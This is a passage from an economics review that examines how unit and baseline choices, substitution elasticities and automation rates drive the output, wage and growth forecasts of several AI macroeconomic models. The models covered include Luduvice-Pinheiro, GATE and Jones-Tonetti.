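The calculation closely reproduces the price experiment, so holding labor supply constant cannot explain the gap in the other two experiments. In the normalized model, doubling the weight leaves output unchanged at first, but it roughly doubles the return on AI capital, so firms accumulate more of it and output rises.

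The next table shows the effect of doubling the weight in a function that uses other units. AI's initial share of income is the same in every row.

| AI capital divided by the composite, in the units used | Immediate effect on output | Long-run effect on output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −4.3% | −3.8% |
| 0.069 | −2.8% | −1.9% |
| 1 (normalized) | 0 | +1.8% |
| 10 | +3.5% | +6.3% |

The second row matches the published result, including the sharp initial fall and partial recovery. A ratio of 0.069 is also close to the simulated economy's ratio of AI capital to equipment, which is about 0.06 in the model's own units. This suggests that Luduvice and Pinheiro estimated a normalized function but then doubled the weight in a version with unnormalized quantities. The formula they give for the simulations contains no baseline quantities.

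Their robustness checks support this explanation. When they raise the elasticity between AI and the composite from 0.89 to 1.20 and then 1.49, the initial skill premium rises from 1.819 to 1.864 and then 1.888. If the function were normalized at the starting point, initial wages would be the same for every elasticity.

The 1.8 percent gain is not a reliable forecast either, because it assumes that AI is initially no better or worse than the inputs it displaces. Luduvice and Pinheiro suggest that a higher weight could mean either that AI performs more tasks or that chief executives are pushing for wider adoption, but a share parameter cannot distinguish between the two. Firms would not freely adopt a technology that lowers output from the same inputs, but they might do so under pressure from executives.

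One of their conclusions does hold in the normalized model. They find that the two changes together raise output by 0.86 percentage points more than the sum of the separate effects, and the normalized model gives about 0.9 points. Cheaper AI capital raises output more when production relies on it more heavily, regardless of the units.

### Halving the price

The price experiment does not change any share parameter, so the choice of units does not affect its main result. When the price of AI capital halves, firms accumulate it until its return falls in line with the lower cost. The stock rises by 89 percent, but output rises by only 1 percent because AI initially earns 1.3 percent of income. Even another 97 percent fall in the price would raise long-run output by about 4 percent in this model.

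The same reasoning applies to the paper's experiment with a tax on AI capital income, which also works through the cost of AI capital. Raising the tax from 27 percent to the revenue-maximizing rate of 92 percent cuts the AI stock by 63 percent and output by 1.8 percent.

Units matter when Luduvice and Pinheiro repeat the price experiment with other elasticities. They report that cheaper AI raises output less when AI is a closer substitute for the composite. If AI's initial share of the bundle's income is instead held at 2.4 percent as the elasticity changes, cheaper AI raises output more when AI is a closer substitute.

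| Elasticity between AI and the composite | Output gain from halving the price, published | Output gain with AI's initial share held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.89 | 1.00% | 0.95% |
| 1.20 | 0.60% | 1.4% |
| 1.49 | 0.36% | 1.9% |

In the published version, changing the elasticity also changes how much AI capital the economy starts with. With the unnormalized quantities inferred above, AI's initial share of the bundle falls to about 1 percent at an elasticity of 1.20 and 0.4 percent at 1.49. Cheaper AI then adds less to output, mainly because firms use so little of it.

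### What eleven years of data can show

Luduvice and Pinheiro estimated the elasticities with the generalized method of moments, which chooses parameters so that the model's predictions match the data on average. They matched wages, labor's share of income, output, and the returns on different kinds of capital. The data run from 1963 to 2024, but the two AI-specific conditions start in 2013 and cover only 11 usable years.

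The standard error of ρ is 0.010, which would put the elasticity between 0.88 and 0.91 with 95 percent confidence. Luduvice and Pinheiro warn that accounting for uncertainty about the parameters they set in advance makes this standard error about four times as large. They also repeated the estimation on 500 resampled datasets, which gave a range of 0.76 to 0.95 for the elasticity.

The upper end of that range reflects their decision to exclude values of ρ between −0.05 and 0.05, because the calculation becomes unstable near zero. A ρ of −0.05 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.95. None of the resampled elasticity estimates exceeded one, but each search began on the complements side. A separate check provides better evidence against substitutes. They fixed ρ at 24 values from −0.5 to 0.5, re-estimated the other parameters each time, and found that the model fitted substantially worse when ρ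 was positive.

That check still assumes that AI's weight stayed constant. With a constant weight, an elasticity below one implies that AI's share of income falls as AI gets cheaper relative to other inputs. But in the chip-based series, the value of the AI stock at current prices grew about sixfold between 2018 and 2024, while its quality-adjusted price fell 85 percent. If the weight was constant and firms had already adjusted their stocks, this growth would require an elasticity of almost 2. The elasticity could still be below one if the weight was rising or firms were still building up their initial stocks. Data on AI capital alone cannot separate these explanations, for the same reason that national data cannot separate substitution from biased technical change.

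The estimates from other starting dates raise a similar doubt. The elasticity is 0.89 when the conditions specific to AI start in 1995, 0.92 when they start in 2000, and 0.90 when they start in 2005. Luduvice and Pinheiro take this as a sign of robustness, but computers in 1995 were not AI capital in any useful sense, so the estimate probably describes computers in general.

*Capital-Skill Complementarity in Firms and in the Aggregate Economy* combines elasticities estimated from French firms and presents the result as the first identification of aggregate capital-skill complementarity that allows arbitrary trends in skill bias, while Luduvice and Pinheiro's estimates depend on holding the relative efficiency of the two groups of workers constant.

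The remaining uncertainty has little effect on forecasts of small changes. The next table shows how much output rises when AI capital grows and all other inputs stay fixed, with AI's initial share of the bundle at 2.4 percent.

| Elasticity between AI and the composite | AI capital × 10 | AI capital × 1,000 | Unlimited AI capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 2.1% | 3.7% | 4.2% |
| 0.89 | 2.6% | 6.3% | 12% |
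| 0.95 | 2.8% | 7.9% | 31% |
| 1.20 | 3.6% | 18% | no ceiling |
| 1.49 | 4.5% | 38% | no ceiling |

AI's share is so small that even a tenfold increase in AI capital has a similar effect on output at every elasticity in the table. Total output therefore provides little information about the elasticity, and the estimate has to rely on prices, returns and income shares.

### What the nesting rules out

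Luduvice and Pinheiro find little support in the data for the idea that AI broadly substitutes for high-skill labor. But if the elasticity were above one, AI would not necessarily lower these workers' wages. With their other estimates and all other inputs fixed, more AI capital lowers high-skill wages only if its elasticity with the composite exceeds about 4.4, and lowers the skill premium only if that elasticity exceeds 2.7. Even their "strong substitutes" value of 1.49 is far below both thresholds.

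The nesting also prevents AI from replacing skilled workers while complementing the equipment they use, because AI has a single elasticity of substitution with the composite of both. If AI and high-skill labor instead form a pair with an elasticity of 2, and the pair combines with equipment at the estimated elasticity of 0.24, a tenfold rise in AI capital lowers high-skill wages by 16 percent. With the same initial income shares, the published nesting raises them by 4 percent. The elasticity of 2 is an assumption, and the published nesting provides no way to test it.

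The model's design also largely insulates low-skill workers from AI. Luduvice and Pinheiro's general model lets AI work directly with both high- and low-skill workers, but the version they estimate excludes AI from low-skill work. They justify this with earlier evidence that equipment has no separate role there, which is weak evidence about software that can do clerical work. They acknowledge that letting AI work directly with low-skill workers would change their finding that it hardly affects them.

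Luduvice and Pinheiro's model has a single high-skill group, so young and experienced graduates are the same input. Luduvice and Pinheiro cite research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that found a 13 percent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, but their model cannot represent this decline separately.

Substitution elasticities also differ across industries. Valdes-Bobes (2025), in *Industry Workforce Heterogeneity and Wage Inequality*, estimated Krusell and colleagues' original model for 53 US industries and found capital-skill complementarity in 44 of them. One substitution parameter ranged from −3.75 to 1 (elasticities from 0.21 to perfect substitution), and the other from −2.23 to 1 (elasticities from 0.31 to perfect substitution). An economy-wide elasticity can therefore change as some industries grow faster than others.

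### One elasticity for every pair of inputs

Toledo and Montes-Rojas (2026), in *Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic Fragmentation*, use a more restrictive production function to study how geopolitical tension affects investment in AI. In their model, political distance between countries makes cross-border investment more expensive, which slows AI adoption. They measure the harm as an equivalent percentage loss of lifetime consumption. In their sensitivity analysis, the elasticity between AI capital and labor is the most important parameter. A 1 percent rise in this elasticity increases the loss by 0.85 percent.

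The paper calls its production function nested, but it has only one level. The same elasticity applies to AI capital, traditional capital and labor, so varying it in the sensitivity analysis also changes how easily traditional capital replaces workers. The results with AI removed show how much this matters. The table gives the consumption loss under moderate geopolitical tension.

| Elasticity between all inputs | Loss with an AI share of 0.15 | Loss with no AI capital |
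|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.42% | 0.26% |
| 1.5 | 0.78% | 0.48% |
| 2.5 | 1.02% | 0.63% |

Raising the elasticity from 0.5 to 2.5 multiplies the loss by 2.4 whether or not the economy has AI capital, so the high ranking is not evidence that substitution between AI and labor is especially important. For traditional capital and labor, most historical estimates also favor the first row over the other two.

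The ranking is doubtful. Toledo and Montes-Rojas report that a 1 percent rise in the AI share increases the loss by only 0.24 percent. But in their own robustness results, raising the share from 0.10 to 0.15 increases the loss from 0.58 to 0.78 percent of consumption, or about 0.73 percent for each 1 percent rise in the share. The losses in the table above imply a comparable figure of only about 0.55 percent for the elasticity of substitution, so on these numbers the AI share matters more.

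They set that share at 0.15 from data on information technology and call it an upper bound. In Luduvice and Pinheiro's model, AI capital earns only 1.3 percent of income.

Their function also has an unstated baseline. They raise each share parameter to the power of one over the elasticity, so the parameters equal income shares at every elasticity only if the measured quantities of traditional capital, labor and AI capital are in the ratio 25:60:15. With half as much AI capital relative to the other inputs, AI's income share is 26 percent at an elasticity of 0.5, 12 percent at 1.5 and 10 percent at 2.5. Varying the elasticity would then also change AI's initial income share, unless the share parameters were recalculated each time.

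## Two task-based growth models: GATE and Jones-Tonetti

Task-based models can avoid some of these problems because they specify which work machines take over and how productive they are at it. Two recent task-based growth models, GATE and Jones-Tonetti, combine tasks through a CES function with σ below one, so tasks that AI cannot do hold back output. Their forecasts still differ widely. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE*, automation raises growth to between 2 and 20 times its recent average of about 3 percent a year, and most tasks can be automated within two decades. In Jones and Tonetti's main scenario, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. The models use different values of σ, but the speed of automation explains more of the gap.

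### How GATE turns compute into output

GATE (the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model) starts with investment in computer chips and in research on hardware and software. Its central quantity is effective compute, which is available computing power multiplied by software efficiency. Better hardware improves only new chips, but better software also raises the effective compute of chips already in use.

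Some of this compute trains AI systems and the rest runs them. The size of the largest training run determines which tasks AI can do. AI does only a small initial share of labor tasks until that run passes a certain size. The share then rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute until it reaches 100 percent. If the rise spans five orders of magnitude of compute, each tenfold increase automates another fifth of the tasks that people did at the start. Extra compute at run time can extend what a system can do, within limits.

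The compute used to run AI on a task, divided by the compute needed to match one person, gives the number of digital workers on that task. The model then adds human and digital workers at each task i and combines the tasks:

T = [∫(human workers + digital workers on task i)^ρ di]^(1/ρ)

Y = A T^0.65 K^0.35.

T is the total labor input, K is capital other than compute, and A is total factor productivity (TFP), which stays constant. The economy reinvests part of its output in chips, research and other capital, which allows more automation. In a review of the model, Golub says this makes labor something an economy can accumulate, like machines.

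### The elasticity and the baseline in GATE

The default ρ in *GATE* is −0.65, which makes σ about 0.61. Epoch AI set it by averaging the values of ρ at the two ends of the range for σ, 0.45 to 0.87, that Knoblach and colleagues reported for the US economy. That average is actually −0.69, but the difference is minor.

A bigger problem is that the range describes substitution between capital and labor, while GATE uses it for substitution between labor tasks. GATE combines capital and labor with a Cobb-Douglas function, whose elasticity of one is outside the range. This choice removes a possible bottleneck. If the elasticity between capital and labor were also 0.61, output could not exceed five times its baseline without more capital, however much labor AI supplied.

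The baseline causes little trouble. Epoch AI sets A so that the model reproduces gross world product, and sets the initial share of automated tasks to match current spending on compute. Digital workers are measured in human equivalents, and all tasks have equal weight. When people do every task and are spread evenly across them, T equals the number of workers for any value of σ. Functions with different values of σ therefore meet at an economy close to today's. At that point, 30 percent of tasks account for 30 percent of labor income.

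The model also has an optional input in fixed supply, such as land, with an arbitrary starting quantity of one trillion. This choice of quantity is harmless too, because A adjusts to offset it.

### How GATE's forecast depends on σ

Users of GATE's online simulator can set ρ from −5 to −0.2, which corresponds to σ between 0.17 and 0.83. Epoch AI's *AI and Explosive Growth Redux* reports that, with the default settings, growth may exceed 20 percent a year once AI has automated 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent requires AI to automate about 50 to 70 percent of them.

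A simplified version of the model comes close to these figures. Suppose AI labor is abundant at every automated task, displaced workers spread evenly over the remaining tasks, and capital grows as fast as output. If f is the share of tasks automated, output is proportional to

(1 − f)^(−1/(1 − σ)),

and it grows at the rate x/(1 − σ), where x is the fraction of the remaining human tasks that AI takes over each year. At GATE's σ, 20 percent growth with 30 percent of tasks automated requires x to be 7.2 percent, or about 5 percent of all labor tasks a year. If automation continues at that pace, growth passes 30 percent when slightly more than half of tasks are automated, in line with Epoch AI's result.

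The table keeps this pace and varies σ.

| Share of tasks automated | σ = 0.17 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.61 | σ = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9% growth a year | 11% | 20% | 54% |
| 50% | 13% | 15% | 29% | 82% |
| 70% | 22% | 27% | 53% | 172% |

The last column is unrealistic even within GATE, where rapid investment in chips and other capital becomes increasingly expensive. Still, the values of σ that users can choose produce very different forecasts. Growth also speeds up within each column, although the pace of automation is constant, because 5 percent of all tasks is a growing fraction of the tasks left to people.

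By default, displaced workers in GATE move freely to other tasks. If they instead leave the labor force, growth in the simplified version falls from 20 to 12 percent when 30 percent of tasks are automated and σ is 0.61. *GATE* describes the effect of this assumption on output growth as typically modest, but it is large in this example.

### Accounting for past automation

Jones and Tonetti start with the historical record. Their production function is

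Y = Z{∫a_i(q_i K_i + h_i L_i)^ρ di}^(1/ρ).

Each task i has a weight a_i, and q_i and h_i are the productivities of capital and labor at that task. Z covers all other sources of productivity. Capital and labor are perfect substitutes within a task, but the tasks are complements. Firms use the cheaper input for each task, and automation happens when they switch a task from labor to capital.

Adding up the tasks gives the familiar CES function, Y = [(BK)^ρ + (AL)^ρ]^(1/ρ), where A is the overall efficiency of labor and B is that of capital. Automation raises A because it concentrates workers on fewer tasks, and lowers B because it spreads capital over more of them. This may explain why B fell 1.0 percent a year in the US private business sector from 1950 to 2023, while A grew 2.3 percent a year.

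To separate automation from other progress, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how fast tasks were automated. In what they call a "heroic measurement", they had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far each was automated at different dates. For private business, the automated share rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023, so machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

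They also assumed that newly automated tasks employ at least as much labor as the average remaining task, based on Moravec's paradox, the observation that work people find hard is often easy for machines. Under this assumption, automation adds at least x/(1 − σ) to the growth of A. With σ at 0.3, that is 1.7/0.7, or 2.4 percent a year, slightly more than A grew. Growth in Z and in people's own productivity at tasks therefore together contributed at most −0.1 percent a year.

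TFP nevertheless grew 1.2 percent a year, so the growth must have come from machines. Capital's share of income averaged 35 percent, which implies that capital productivity at the task level grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than labor productivity. The gap was at least 3.2 points in every sector in the study.

Automating a task doesn't raise productivity at first, because firms switch when a machine and a worker would do the task at the same cost. The gain comes later, as the machine improves faster than a person would. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if the set of automated tasks had not changed after 1950, later TFP growth in the private business sector would have been at least 87 percent lower.

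The result of at least 3 points depends on σ and ChatGPT's judgments. The table gives the minimum gap for four of the six sectors.

| Assumption | Private business | Agriculture | Computers | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.1 | 2.2 points | 2.3 | 6.9 | 1.9 |
| σ = 0.3 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 9.5 | 3.8 |
| σ = 0.5 | 6.2 | 4.9 | 14.1 | 7.3 |
| σ = 0.3, automation rate halved | 0.1 | 0.7 | 2.0 | −1.0 |

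If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the data no longer show that machines improved much faster than people, except in a few sectors. This estimate is plausibly too high, because the instructions for the task lists excluded work that did not exist in 1950. People do much of this newer work, so leaving it out makes the human share of tasks appear to shrink faster than it did.

The accounting also cannot separate σ from the automation rate, x, because they enter almost entirely through x/(1 − σ). In their January slides, *Past Automation and Future AI*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) used 0.5 as the main value of σ. Lowering it to zero gave the same minimum gaps as halving the automation rate.

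### Task weights and productivity

In this model, the weight of a task cannot be distinguished from how productive people and machines are at it. Jones and Tonetti move the weight inside the parentheses:

a_i(q_i K_i)^ρ = (a_i^(1/ρ) q_i K_i)^ρ.

The same step works for labor. Output depends only on the products a_i^(1/ρ) q_i and a_i^(1/ρ) h_i, so doubling a task's weight has the same effect as dividing both inputs' productivity in that task by 2^(−1/ρ), which is 1.35 at σ = 0.3. Data on output, inputs and costs therefore cannot distinguish an important task (high weight) from a difficult one (low productivity).

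This is harmless if the weights stay constant, since weights and productivities that multiply to the same values give the same forecast. If the weights change, however, it affects how we interpret history. Suppose people became 0.4 percent more productive each year at the tasks they still do, while the weight of those tasks rose 1 percent a year. The accounting would then show almost no improvement in labor productivity.

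Jones and Tonetti conclude that they can count all tasks equally when measuring automation, because the weights are already included in productivity. But the measured automation rate depends on how finely the list divides the work. Suppose people still do 20 tasks on a list and machines take over one of them this year, a rate of 5 percent. If the list had split that task into five, machines would have taken over 5 of 24 tasks, a rate of 21 percent.

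Replacing x with the fraction of labor employed at the newly automated tasks avoids this problem, because that fraction doesn't depend on the list. Jones and Tonetti assume that these tasks use at least an average amount of labor, to make the count a safe minimum. But whether the count is a safe minimum also depends on the list, so employment data would be a better basis.

### How weak links limit growth

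Jones and Tonetti call tasks that hold back output weak links. To show their effect, they ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at tasks that earn a share s of income. With everything else fixed, output is multiplied by

[1/(1 − s)]^(σ/(1 − σ)).

Software accounts for about 2 percent of US GDP. Under the ceiling formula from the normalized CES function, infinitely productive software would therefore raise GDP by about 2 percent if σ is 0.5 and by 0.9 percent if σ is 0.3.

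They also consider cognitive work, which they assume earns a third of GDP, or half of all labor income. Their calculation leaves the displaced workers idle. The table also includes a version in which those workers move to the remaining labor tasks and are as productive as the people already doing them.

| σ | GDP gain, workers idle | GDP gain, workers move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 19% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 100% |
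| 0.61 | 87% | 154% |

With σ at 0.3, moving the workers more than doubles the gain. The effect of automating all but the last few tasks is even more sensitive to σ. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for 95 percent of income, and no workers move, output rises 3.6-fold at σ = 0.3 and 100-fold at σ = 0.61.

Jones and Tonetti chose 0.3 because the meta-analysis by Gechert and colleagues found that value for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor. Jones and Tonetti argue that such estimates are an upper bound on σ between tasks, since firms respond to higher wages partly by automating more tasks, which makes capital and labor look more substitutable. If they are right, GATE's 0.61 is also an upper bound, because it too comes from estimates for capital and labor.

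Their other evidence is that computers' share of income in the private business sector fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent recently, although computing power grew enormously. Computers probably took over more tasks in that period, which would raise their share, so the decline suggests that σ is below one. It doesn't show whether σ is closer to 0.3 or 0.6.

### When research is automated too

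In Jones and Tonetti's forecasts, a constant fraction of output pays for research, which produces ideas that make machines and people more productive. Better machines take over more tasks, output rises, and research spending rises with it.

They measure the strength of this feedback with a number Φ. If Φ is above one, growth becomes explosive even with a constant population. They show that it is approximately

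Φ = [growth of labor productivity at tasks + x/(1 − σ)] / growth of output.

Jones and Tonetti assume that labor productivity at tasks grows 0.5 percent a year, and they use 3 percent for output growth. Their main scenario uses the private business sector's automation rate, 1.7 percent. In the other scenario, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer sector, and the automation rate is about 4 percent. The table applies the formula to other values.

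| σ | Φ at an automation rate of 0.85% | Φ at 1.7% | Φ at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 1.65 |
| 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.98 | 2.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 1.30 | 2.83 |
| 0.61 | 0.89 | 1.60 | 3.55 |

The full model gives 0.95 for the main scenario, just below the threshold, and 2.06 for the computer scenario. In the main scenario, growth would slowly rise toward 19 percent a year. With GATE's σ, the same automation rate would make growth explosive.

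A small change in parameters is enough to push Φ past one, the threshold for explosive growth. In the main scenario, Φ depends on capital's long-run share of income, which is 1/[μ(1 − σ)], where μ describes how quickly machines' relative productivity falls as tasks get harder to automate. Φ reaches one when this share is 37.7 percent, only slightly above the 36 percent that Jones and Tonetti report. The actual share in 2023 was 42 percent. Jones and Tonetti give μ as 3.46, but that value implies a long-run share of 41 percent and a Φ of 1.13. A μ of 3.93 gives the published results, and the paper lists 3.93 for a neighboring parameter, so the two values were probably swapped in print.

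These data therefore cannot establish whether growth eventually explodes, but the forecast for the next few decades is much more stable. In the January draft, Jones and Tonetti found that output in 2060 would be 19 percent higher than if growth stayed constant. The January slides used a σ of 0.5 and had a Φ of 1.40. In the March version, which uses a σ of 0.3, the gain is 13 percent. Other parts of the calibration also changed, so σ does not explain the whole difference.

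Jones and Tonetti simulated three long-run outcomes: machines eventually do every task, people always keep some, or the human share shrinks toward zero without reaching it. In the main scenario, the three paths are indistinguishable for 75 years.

Changing how fast machines improve has a much larger effect. In the computer scenario, growth exceeds 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and output becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. This scenario starts with 4.2 percent growth in 2020, about twice the actual trend, so it describes an economy where rapid automation had already begun.

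### Where the two models disagree

The table compares the main ingredients and where each comes from.

| Ingredient | GATE | Jones-Tonetti model |
|---|---|---|
| σ between tasks | 0.61, borrowed from capital-labor estimates | 0.3, borrowed from capital-labor estimates |
| Tasks automated so far | Calibrated to current compute spending | 81% in 2023, estimated with ChatGPT |
| Future automation | Assumed to rise with the logarithm of training compute, up to 100% | Follows from machine productivity, calibrated to 1950–2023; the long-run limit is assumed |
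| Productivity at newly automated tasks | Assumed compute requirement per digital worker | Machines and people cost the same at the switch; later improvement is calibrated |
| Research feedback | Hardware and software research, calibrated to past progress; no effect on TFP | Research improves machines and people at all tasks; strength of the feedback calibrated |
| Investment | Chosen by a planner who maximizes welfare | Assumed to be 20% of output |

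The formula x/(1 − σ) applies to both models, so it can show roughly how much of the difference comes from σ. To grow at 20 percent, the simplified GATE economy must automate 7.2 percent of the remaining human tasks a year. In the main Jones-Tonetti calibration, the initial rate is 1.7 percent.

| Automation rate | Growth from automation, σ = 0.3 | Growth from automation, σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
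| 1.7% a year | 2.5% a year | 4.4% a year |
| 7.2% a year | 11% | 20% |

Replacing 0.3 with 0.61 multiplies the growth rate by about 1.8, while replacing the slower automation rate with the faster one multiplies it by more than 4. This comparison is approximate because GATE counts only labor tasks, while Jones and Tonetti also count tasks that machines took over long ago.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the divide largely to economists' view of weak links as serious constraints. That explains only part of the difference here, because GATE has weak links too. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor puts more emphasis on timing. He or she expects automation to happen earlier than Jones does, and so expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest scenario.

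The two disagreements are connected, though. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will accelerate only when machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. With a low σ, automation has to go further before output rises much, and in the Jones-Tonetti model this also delays the extra research that would speed up automation.

The models also differ in how much automating a task saves at first. In the Jones-Tonetti model, the saving starts at zero. In GATE, AI can do a task once training compute crosses a threshold, and by then it may already be far cheaper than a person. If AI costs 1 percent of the wage, automating 1 percent of labor tasks immediately cuts the cost of the labor input by 2.1 percent at a σ of 0.61. New AI systems can acquire abilities suddenly, which favors GATE's approach, but the size of the saving depends on the assumed compute requirements.

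GATE's research feedback is narrower because AI in the model cannot speed up research outside computing. *GATE* acknowledges that this may make its forecasts too conservative. On the other hand, its planner accounts for all the benefits of research to society, while real companies capture only some of them and would probably invest less.

Neither model provides direct evidence on the future rate of automation. Jones and Tonetti's estimate covers automation by tractors, assembly lines and older software, and GATE's depends on an assumed relationship between training compute and the tasks automated. Most of the gap between the forecasts would remain even with a better estimate of σ.

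### Imposing a path for automation

Some models specify the path of automation directly. Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, uses a CES function in which an index I gives the share of tasks that capital does:

Y = A[(1 − I)^(1/σ)(A_L L)^ρ + I^(1/σ)(A_K K)^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Raising I by one percentage point, with all inputs fixed, changes output by approximately

[1/(1 − σ)] × [labor's income share/(1 − I) − capital's income share/I] percent.

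The effect depends on how many tasks the modeler considers automated at the start. The table uses a capital share of 35 percent and a σ of 0.5, which are illustrative values, not Wossnig's.

| Initial share of tasks automated | Effect on output of automating another 1% of tasks |
|---|---|
| 20% | −1.9% |
| 35% | 0 |
| 50% | +1.2% |
| 80% | +5.6% |

This is the same difficulty as in Luduvice and Pinheiro's experiment with AI's weight. In the first row, the initial figures imply that machines are worse than people at the average task, so more automation lowers output. In the last row, they imply that machines are much better.

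Jones and Tonetti avoid the problem by letting firms decide which tasks to automate. At their 2023 values, forcing the automation of another 1 percent of tasks in a model like Wossnig's would raise output by 3.6 percent. In their own model the immediate effect is zero, because machines only just match people at the next task to be automated. The effect is also zero in a function normalized at today's inputs, but only by assumption, whereas in Jones and Tonetti's model it follows from firms minimizing their costs.

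Wossnig uses the simulation mainly to compare taxes and presents the results as conditional on the model's assumptions. The results also depend on an imposed path for the profits that AI owners earn from their intellectual property. In a country that imports AI, foreigners eventually own about 70 percent of the capital if these profits stay at about an eighth of output, and almost all of it if they rise with automation.

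### Does σ stay constant when firms reorganize?

All these models keep σ constant while the organization of work changes completely. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) study this change inside firms in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*. In their model, each firm needs a fixed sequence of steps to make its product, and no amount of one step can replace another, so σ within the firm is zero. They show that, under additional assumptions, many such firms together behave like an economy with a CES production function.

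As with Oberfield and Raval's manufacturing plants, the aggregate elasticity of substitution can be higher than the elasticity within each part. Their formula comes from a different model, but it shows how AI could change the aggregate elasticity. Suppose σ within each plant is zero, customers respond to price differences with an elasticity of 4, and costs are split equally between plants with a capital share of 20 percent and plants with a share of 60 percent. The aggregate elasticity is then 0.67. If AI leads the plants to adopt more similar methods, with capital shares of 30 and 50 percent, the aggregate elasticity falls to 0.17.

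This result supports using a CES function for the whole economy. But σ reflects how firms differ, so it is not a fixed feature of technology, and AI may change it by changing those differences.

Demirer and colleagues also explain why reorganization can happen in jumps. A firm can form what they call a chain, in which AI does several consecutive steps and a person checks only the final result. Suppose a worker needs 12 minutes for each of three steps, and checking AI's work takes 15 minutes however many steps it covers. If AI fails at any step, it has to redo the chain and the worker has to check it again. With a success rate of p at each step, the expected checking time is 15/p³ minutes, compared with 36 minutes to do the work by hand.

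Using AI for a single step is never worthwhile, because checking the step takes longer than doing it. Using AI for the full three-step chain becomes worthwhile once p exceeds about 0.75. As p rises from 0.50 to 0.74, therefore, no steps are automated, and all three are automated by the time it reaches 0.76.

Their data fit this account. AI does consecutive steps together far more often than would happen by chance, and it is more likely to do a given step when it also does the neighboring ones. Firms use AI for fewer of the steps suited to it when those steps are scattered through a workflow.

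Jones and Tonetti find that switching a task from manual work to AI adds nothing to productivity by itself. With chaining, this still holds if AI improves gradually, because the chain costs the same as manual work at the moment of the switch. But their automation rate could stay low for years and then rise suddenly, so the average since 1950 is a weak guide to the future rate. GATE allows much faster automation, but AI's ability to do a task in that model depends only on compute, not on the tasks around it.

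Chains also make substitution uneven. When many firms are close to switching, a small fall in the price of AI can move a lot of work from people to machines. Once they have switched, another fall of the same size may move very little. An elasticity measured in one period would therefore be wrong for the other.

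## Growth and wage results that do not depend on units

Some conclusions about AI do not depend on the choice of units or baseline, because they involve only elasticities, income shares and growth rates. They concern how growth and labor's share of income change as capital accumulates, and whether more AI raises or lowers wages. Most give the direction of a change but not its size or timing.

### Growth and the labor share as capital accumulates

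*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) shows that long-run growth depends mainly on whether capital can become a close enough substitute for labor. The table shows how a CES function behaves as capital per worker rises without limit and technology stays constant.

| σ between capital and labor | Output | Labor's share of income |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Approaches a ceiling set by labor | Rises toward 100% |
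| 1 | Keeps rising, but more slowly than capital | Constant |
| Above 1 | Becomes proportional to capital | Falls toward zero |

The last column follows because the ratio of capital income to labor income is proportional to (K/L)^ρ. As K/L rises, the income ratio shrinks toward zero if ρ is negative and grows without bound if ρ is positive. Measuring capital in thousands of dollars instead of dollars multiplies K/L by a constant, which does not change either limit.

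The limits do not show how long the change takes. The next table shows the growth in capital per worker needed to cut labor's share from an assumed 60 percent to 10 percent.

| σ | Required growth in capital per worker | Years at 2% a year | Years at 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2.7 trillion-fold | 1,450 | 300 |
| 1.3 | 79,000-fold | 570 | 118 |
| 2 | 182-fold | 263 | 55 |
| 5 | 26-fold | 164 | 34 |

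If σ is above one, output can grow forever without technical progress, but only if investment stays above depreciation. Suppose capital earns 40 percent of income, equals three years of output and loses 5 percent of its value a year. If σ is 2, the economy would have to invest 94 percent of its output to keep growing through accumulation alone. Even if capital and labor were perfect substitutes, it would have to invest 38 percent. AI would therefore probably have to make capital more productive as well. If capital's productivity keeps rising at a steady rate, growth eventually accelerates without limit.

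When σ is below one, long-run growth has to come from more efficient labor. Trammell and Korinek put this at about 2 percent a year in rich countries since the Industrial Revolution.

### Automating every task

A low σ between tasks does not protect labor's share if machines keep taking over more tasks. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, study an economy where capital does a fraction β of tasks and labor does the rest. The ratio of capital income to labor income is

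[β/(1 − β)]^(1/σ) × (K/L)^ρ.

Automation raises the first term, while capital accumulation lowers the second if σ is below one. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, and not too quickly, the two effects eventually balance. Labor then keeps a stable share of income while its share of tasks shrinks toward zero.

That share is about two-thirds in their simulation, but the figure depends on units. Their formula for capital's long-run share is (K/Y)^ρ. If capital equals three years of output and ρ is −1, the formula gives one-third. If output is measured per month instead, K/Y is 36 and the formula gives 1/36. The full formula multiplies K/Y by the productivity of machines, which would cancel the change of units, but the short version sets that productivity to one.

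Once machines can do every task, output is AK, where A is now the output per year from one unit of capital. If A grows at rate g, and the economy invests a fraction s of output and loses a fraction δ of its capital each year, output grows at rate g + sA − δ. Growth therefore accelerates as A rises. Aghion and colleagues show that if machines can also do all research, output becomes infinite in finite time under fairly general conditions.

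If σ is exactly one in both production and research, growth can explode before machines do everything. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that the returns to research effort are about a third as strong as the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. With that estimate and machines doing all research, their condition for an explosion is a capital share of income in production above two-thirds.

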